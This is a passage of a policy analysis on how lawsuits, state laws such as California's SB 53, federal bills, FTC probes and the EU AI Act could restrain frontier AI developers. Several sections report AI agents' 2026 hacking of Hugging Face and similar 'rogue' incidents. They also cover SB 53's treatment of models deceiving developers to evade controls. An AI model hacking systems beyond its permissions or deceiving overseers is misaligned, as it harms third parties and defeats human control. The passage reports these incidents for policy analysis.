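The Constitution may be a greater obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. An $800 million award to a victim who had lost $1 million would be 800 times the compensation. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also bars juries from punishing a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and Weil's awards would mostly concern people who had not yet been harmed. A statute authorizing the awards would give developers fair warning, but it might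 not satisfy the courts.

Developers' limited assets also weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits. An $80 billion judgment could bankrupt many developers, and a developer close to bankruptcy has little more to lose by taking risks. Weil's insurance requirement would help only if insurers were willing to sell the coverage.

Lawsuits are also slow. The Facebook biometric case took almost six years to reach an approved settlement. Garcia's case took 15 months and the authors' case about two years, which is fast for litigation but long enough for a frontier developer to release several generations of models. Weil's approach requires an accident to happen first, and a disaster might come without a smaller accident before it.

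Delay matters less if companies act on the expectation of liability, as Google did when it withheld its selfie feature in Texas. But Google faced a penalty set by statute, and could avoid it by blocking one feature in one state. The awards Weil proposes would be far less certain, and a company might be sure of avoiding them only by postponing its most important product. His proposal would probably do much more good as a statute that clearly states how to calculate awards than if judges had to develop it case by case.

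### Getting into court

People who are only at risk of harm have trouble suing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The class had 8,185 members, but the company had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to potential lenders and others. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court, because an error that stayed in the company's files had not caused them concrete harm.

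Congress cannot get around this rule just by writing a right to sue into a statute. A person who fears a dangerous model therefore cannot collect damages in federal court for that fear alone. They could ask for a court order to stop the developer, but would have to show that the harm was imminent and substantial. Anthropic had trouble using its own test results to persuade governments of the danger, and an outsider would have less evidence.

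State courts can be more open than federal courts to lawsuits that don't allege actual harm, which is why *Rosenbach* made BIPA so powerful in Illinois. A state could likewise let people sue AI developers over missing safeguards, if its constitution allowed it.

Arbitration clauses keep many users who have suffered a concrete harm out of court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court let companies enforce contracts that send customers to private arbitration one at a time. OpenAI's US terms in 2025 required this for most disputes, though new users had 30 days to opt out. A mother who testified anonymously to the Senate alongside Garcia that year said Character.AI had tried to hold her son to terms he accepted at 15, which would have capped the company's liability at $100.

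Such clauses most weaken claims that are small individually but large together, since few people will arbitrate over $1,000. They have less force against people who never agreed to them. The authors did not sue as Claude users, and the people in Clearview's database had not signed anything. Bystanders hurt by an AI system would have the same advantage.

Insurers are also retreating from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, a fifth of the size of Anthropic's settlement with the authors. One of the newspaper's sources disputed the $300 million figure.

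An insurer that covers a developer has a reason to inspect its safeguards and charge more when they are weak. If the policy excludes AI claims, the insurer no longer has that reason, and victims depend on what the company itself can pay. A large developer can draw on its investors, but a small company that builds an app on someone else's model often cannot, as the Character.AI case suggests.

### Bills that would create a right to sue

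The most important federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, settling the question that Conway answered only for Garcia's case. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer for a defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also bar developers from using contracts to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

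The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Even if enacted, it would mostly help people who have already been hurt. It would make chatbot injury suits easier but would not let anyone sue over a catastrophic risk.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published information about how their models work. This could lead developers to disclose more, but it would remove a financial reason to fix the problems they disclose.

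States have gone further. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The law resembles BIPA, except that plaintiffs must have suffered an injury, which *Rosenbach* did not require in Illinois. It is therefore likely to produce fewer suits over missing paperwork and to put less pressure on companies whose violations have not yet hurt anyone.

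A 2025 bill in Rhode Island came closer to Weil's ideas. It would have made developers of advanced models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the models, but it did not pass that year.

### Who can enforce a broken safety promise?

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, then secretly skips the tests. If nobody is hurt, a user who sues has almost nothing to claim. A safety framework is not usually part of the user's contract, and state consumer laws often require that the user lost money. A subscriber might argue that they paid for a safer product than they got, but their damages might be only part of a $20 monthly fee.

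Investors have a better claim if the company's shares are publicly traded, as Anthropic's now are. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. But their damages depend on the fall in the share price, not on the danger to the public. If a company skipped a safety test and its shares rose because the product came out early, investors would have lost nothing.

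The FTC can use its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices to act without an injured plaintiff when a company misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It can demand internal documents before it files a case, while a private plaintiff usually gets them only after a judge has allowed the suit to proceed.

The agency is now using these powers on frontier developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding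 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

An agency order can require a design change, which the authors' settlement did not. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company violates it, as it did when it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. A developer might therefore break one safety promise at little direct cost.

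The FTC's priorities also depend on politics. The investigation began a few months after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the company's supporters may suspect retaliation. The subpoena to OpenAI, which took over the Pentagon work, is some evidence against that. A future administration could also drop the investigation, whereas private plaintiffs do not need an official's permission to continue their lawsuits.

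State attorneys general offer a partial answer, because there are many of them and they belong to both parties. Eight sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits shared lawyers and long passages of text. But each state filed its own suit, so no single federal official could have withdrawn all eight.

Neither public officials nor private plaintiffs can do much about a promise that a company openly withdraws. Deception law punishes misleading statements, and Anthropic was open about dropping its promise to pause. A stronger right to sue over broken promises could encourage developers to make vaguer ones. BIPA avoided this problem because the legislature wrote the duties, so a company could not escape them by editing its own policy.

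## Could state and local limits restrain AI developers, and would a general law do better?

States have more power over frontier developers than cities do, but state laws mostly require companies to follow safety rules that the companies write themselves. A general law could cover every developer in the country and carry much larger penalties. The European Union has one, though there is little evidence so far that it has restrained a frontier developer.

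### What a city or state can control

| What it controls | Example | Likely effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own purchases | A city bars its departments from using a model | A small loss of sales |
| Land and power | A town refuses to allow a data center | Delay and higher costs, unless the company builds elsewhere |
| Products sold to its residents | California's rules for companion chatbots | A changed product, or one withheld from that state |
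| Companies based there | California's SB 53 | Duties that reach training and internal use |

A city can give orders to its own police, but a frontier developer sells to businesses and individuals everywhere and would lose little if one city stopped buying from it.

A state can regulate sales to its residents. Companies have responded to biometric laws by withholding a feature from Illinois or Texas, but withholding a flagship model from California, the most populous state, would cost them much more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also headquartered in California, so the state can regulate what they do before they sell anything.

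San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, can't restrict frontier AI the way it restricted face recognition, because California's law overrides any local rule adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Voters turn against data centers

In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the computer facilities where developers train and run their models. The measures included bans and temporary moratoria (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026). Only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which quotes CNBC and Bloomberg.

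Few of these voters seem to have been trying to slow AI research. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concern about local control. Most of these voters would get what they wanted even if a company built in the next county instead.

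Local limits are likely to displace AI projects. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer went ahead with the project on the same site, outside the city limits, after switching to a cooling system that uses less water and arranging to buy power from the local utility.

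Local opposition can still cause delays. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of data center projects that opponents blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025. That figure doesn't show how much of the construction later went ahead elsewhere.

The formula for company pauses applies here too. If towns with bans had 5% of the country's planned capacity and developers moved four-fifths of it elsewhere, total construction would fall by 1%. A statewide moratorium would cover a larger share and make moving harder. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, though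 a US senator can't repeal a state tax break.

Even a shortage of computing power might not slow the most dangerous work first, because a developer could limit customers' use and keep its remaining computers for training. Data center limits therefore look like a weak and poorly targeted restraint on frontier AI, unless many large states adopt them at once.

### How a voluntary framework becomes a duty

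California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

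- publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models it uses only internally;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

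The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

The first duty matters most for self-regulation. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment, or perhaps a deception case. Now the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still decides what the framework requires, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

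A company can also leave its strongest promises out of the document the law requires. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which may therefore never have been a legal duty.

Vague wording also causes trouble. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with "High" hacking abilities. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can usually offer a plausible reading under which it complied.

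SB 53's $1 million penalty is also small. It is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and about what an Illinois employer could owe for scanning 1,000 workers' fingers without consent. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. That can matter a great deal, as BIPA defendants learned after *Cothron*, but a court would have to count a very large number of violations before the total worried a frontier developer.

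California lawmakers had considered stronger rules, but in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then moved away from liability and toward transparency. Late changes to SB 53 included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. MultiState describes a similar retreat by states from broad bans on police use of face recognition.

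### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer as California's law. New York cut the act's maximum penalties by 90% before it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois passed a third version, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

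| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
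| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general |
| Private right of action | None | None | None |
| Local AI rules | Barred on catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Barred |

Besides receiving incident reports, the new New York office can write further rules and fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company.

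Illinois made the biggest change by requiring annual audits. New York and California both considered a similar requirement but dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. An auditor can at least tell the state whether a company has followed its framework, which customers and rivals could not find out.

None of the three laws lets an injured member of the public sue, not even the one in Illinois, where the biometric law became powerful because individuals could enforce it. California's law does let employees who work on critical safety risks sue if their company punishes them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it had another reason. This right may matter more than the fines, since staff are often the first to know that a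 company has skipped a test.

### California's first attempts at enforcement

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which excluded the near misses that regulators could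 learn most from.

Newsom responded with an executive order on September 18. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, he gave state agencies about two months to recommend whether to require independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Most new laws would not take effect until the following January, so even if the legislature acted quickly, the law would lag behind AI development.

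The attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted faster by using older laws. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. The suit accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

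Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Boone describes claims that OpenAI deceived the public and created a public nuisance, but none under SB 53. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state can sue over one without finding an injured individual, whereas the lack of one stops most private suits over future catastrophes.

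Courts have not settled whether risky AI testing counts as a nuisance. OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen" messages. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena powers had trouble getting information that METR's staff might see when a company invites them in.

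### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could pass a statute that preempts, or overrides, all three state laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of federal money. The main fund at risk was for broadband, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

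An executive order directs federal agencies but does not cancel a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal move to do so since that order. EPIC is right about the president but slightly too broad about agencies, because a federal rule can override state law if Congress has given the agency that power. No statute clearly gives any agency the power to set safety rules for frontier models.

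The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but that argument is harder to win after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them.

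The main court fight so far has been over Colorado's 2024 act, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls the test case. The act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it would not necessarily settle whether a state can regulate the training of frontier models. SB 53 was still in force in mid-November.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*,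 2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had not enacted a preemption law by the end of November.

### How much do conflicting state rules cost?

Supporters of preemption say 50 sets of rules would waste money and slow American companies down. This is a reasonable worry about the hundreds of AI bills on other subjects, since a small firm that makes hiring software might have to learn a different definition of discrimination in each state.

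The objection is weak against the frontier laws, which apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer can also satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. For example, reporting every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The main duties don't conflict, because none requires something that another state forbids. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three laws have already become a national standard in practice, because developers will operate the same models in all three states.

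States can also produce evidence that Congress lacks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. Several contributors later took jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not entirely detached from it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

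The state experiments have not tested much, however. CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed, while those that required little beyond what companies were already doing became law. Congress may therefore learn from the states how well disclosure works, but not what happens when a state makes a developer stop.

Preemption might still be worth accepting in exchange for a strong federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's audits would go further than anything in force in California. All three states have planned for a federal replacement by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as strict as its own. The danger is that Congress would replace the state rules with something weaker, as EFF warned it might in biometric privacy.

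### Europe's general law

Critics of piecemeal restraints can point to the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Two of its bans deal directly with face recognition and have applied since February 2025.

The first forbids AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its gallery. The second stops police from using live face identification in public places, with three exceptions:

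- searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of terrorism;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

Even then, a national law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve it first. Companies that break either ban can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

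No regulator appears to have fined anyone for face recognition under the AI Act, and experience with the EU's older data protection law is not very encouraging. By 2024, regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands had fined Clearview more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the law applies to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria because the fines had not stopped the company. Öge and Quintin (2025), in *Global Frameworks for Regulating Facial Recognition Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that Clearview has exploited gaps between countries' rules.

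European regulators have had more success against Clearview's users than against the company itself, because the users can't move out of their jurisdiction. Sweden fined its own police about €250,000 in 2021 because officers had used the software. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. A general law therefore seems to have restricted the use of Clearview's software much more than the company's scraping.

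The ban on live identification also has a gap, because police may still search recorded footage. Such searches are subject to rules for "high-risk" systems, but an amendment has postponed those rules until December 2027. In March 2025, Hungary allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including a Pride march. Civil liberties groups argued that the searches were fast enough to count as live, but a government can reply that the searches use still pictures taken earlier. San Francisco's ban avoids this gap by covering every kind of face search by city departments.

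#### Duties for frontier developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. CSIS notes that the EU law also covers more kinds of harm than any state law does, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

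Much of this resembles SB 53, but the European Commission has stronger enforcement powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power no American state has given itself over frontier models.

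Frontier developers should be easier to regulate than Clearview, because they have European offices, customers and revenue to lose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, which describes one way to meet their legal duties, while Meta refused. But signing only states an intention to comply, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model yet. Even if a developer had to stop selling a model in Europe, it could still use the model for research in California.

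### What happened in Britain without a specific law

Britain left the EU before the AI Act was passed and has no statute specifically on police face recognition. Its police rely on their general powers, limited by data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and continued using the technology.

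The Guardian and Liberty Investigates found that British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. London's Metropolitan Police scanned over 3 million in the year to September 2025. It made 962 arrests and recorded 10 false alerts, eight of them for Black people. That is a very low error rate, but police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest. Selinger and Hartzog's objection to accurate mass surveillance applies better here than to most American police searches, which start with a picture of one suspect.

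A London police force can routinely use live facial recognition, which the EU's AI Act allows police to use only in exceptional cases. This contrast supports the case for a general law, but the comparison is imperfect because police in most EU countries seldom used the technology before the ban. The ban may therefore have prevented growth in its use, which is hard to measure.

A law on facial recognition would not necessarily reduce police scanning in Britain either, because whether a general law restrains a technology depends on what legislators want. When the government opened a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025, it wanted police to use the technology more widely. A statute could limit watchlists and require independent approval while removing the legal doubts that make some forces hesitate. Virginia's legislature did something similar when it replaced its ban with rules.

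The US government can also act against developers without a general law. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. This was faster than any of the statutes, but there was no vote and no public standard for when officials should do it again.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

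The most ambitious federal proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would replace self-regulation with federal bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

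A general law would avoid several weaknesses of the state laws. Developers could not write their own limits, move to another state or use an American rival's decision to go ahead as an excuse to do the same. They could still use foreign rivals as an excuse, which is why some developers want an international agreement first.

The bill has almost no chance of passing soon. It will lapse with the current Congress in January 2027. Trump said in November that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Sanders also backed the failed bill for a moratorium on face recognition.

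Definitions would be another obstacle. Reason argues that the list of precursor traits would make some of today's AI illegal. That would unite every large developer against the bill, though supporters might consider it a strength. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Jayapal and Markey similarly narrowed their aims on face recognition. Casar's ban would need an especially careful definition because leading developers already use their models to help build the next ones.
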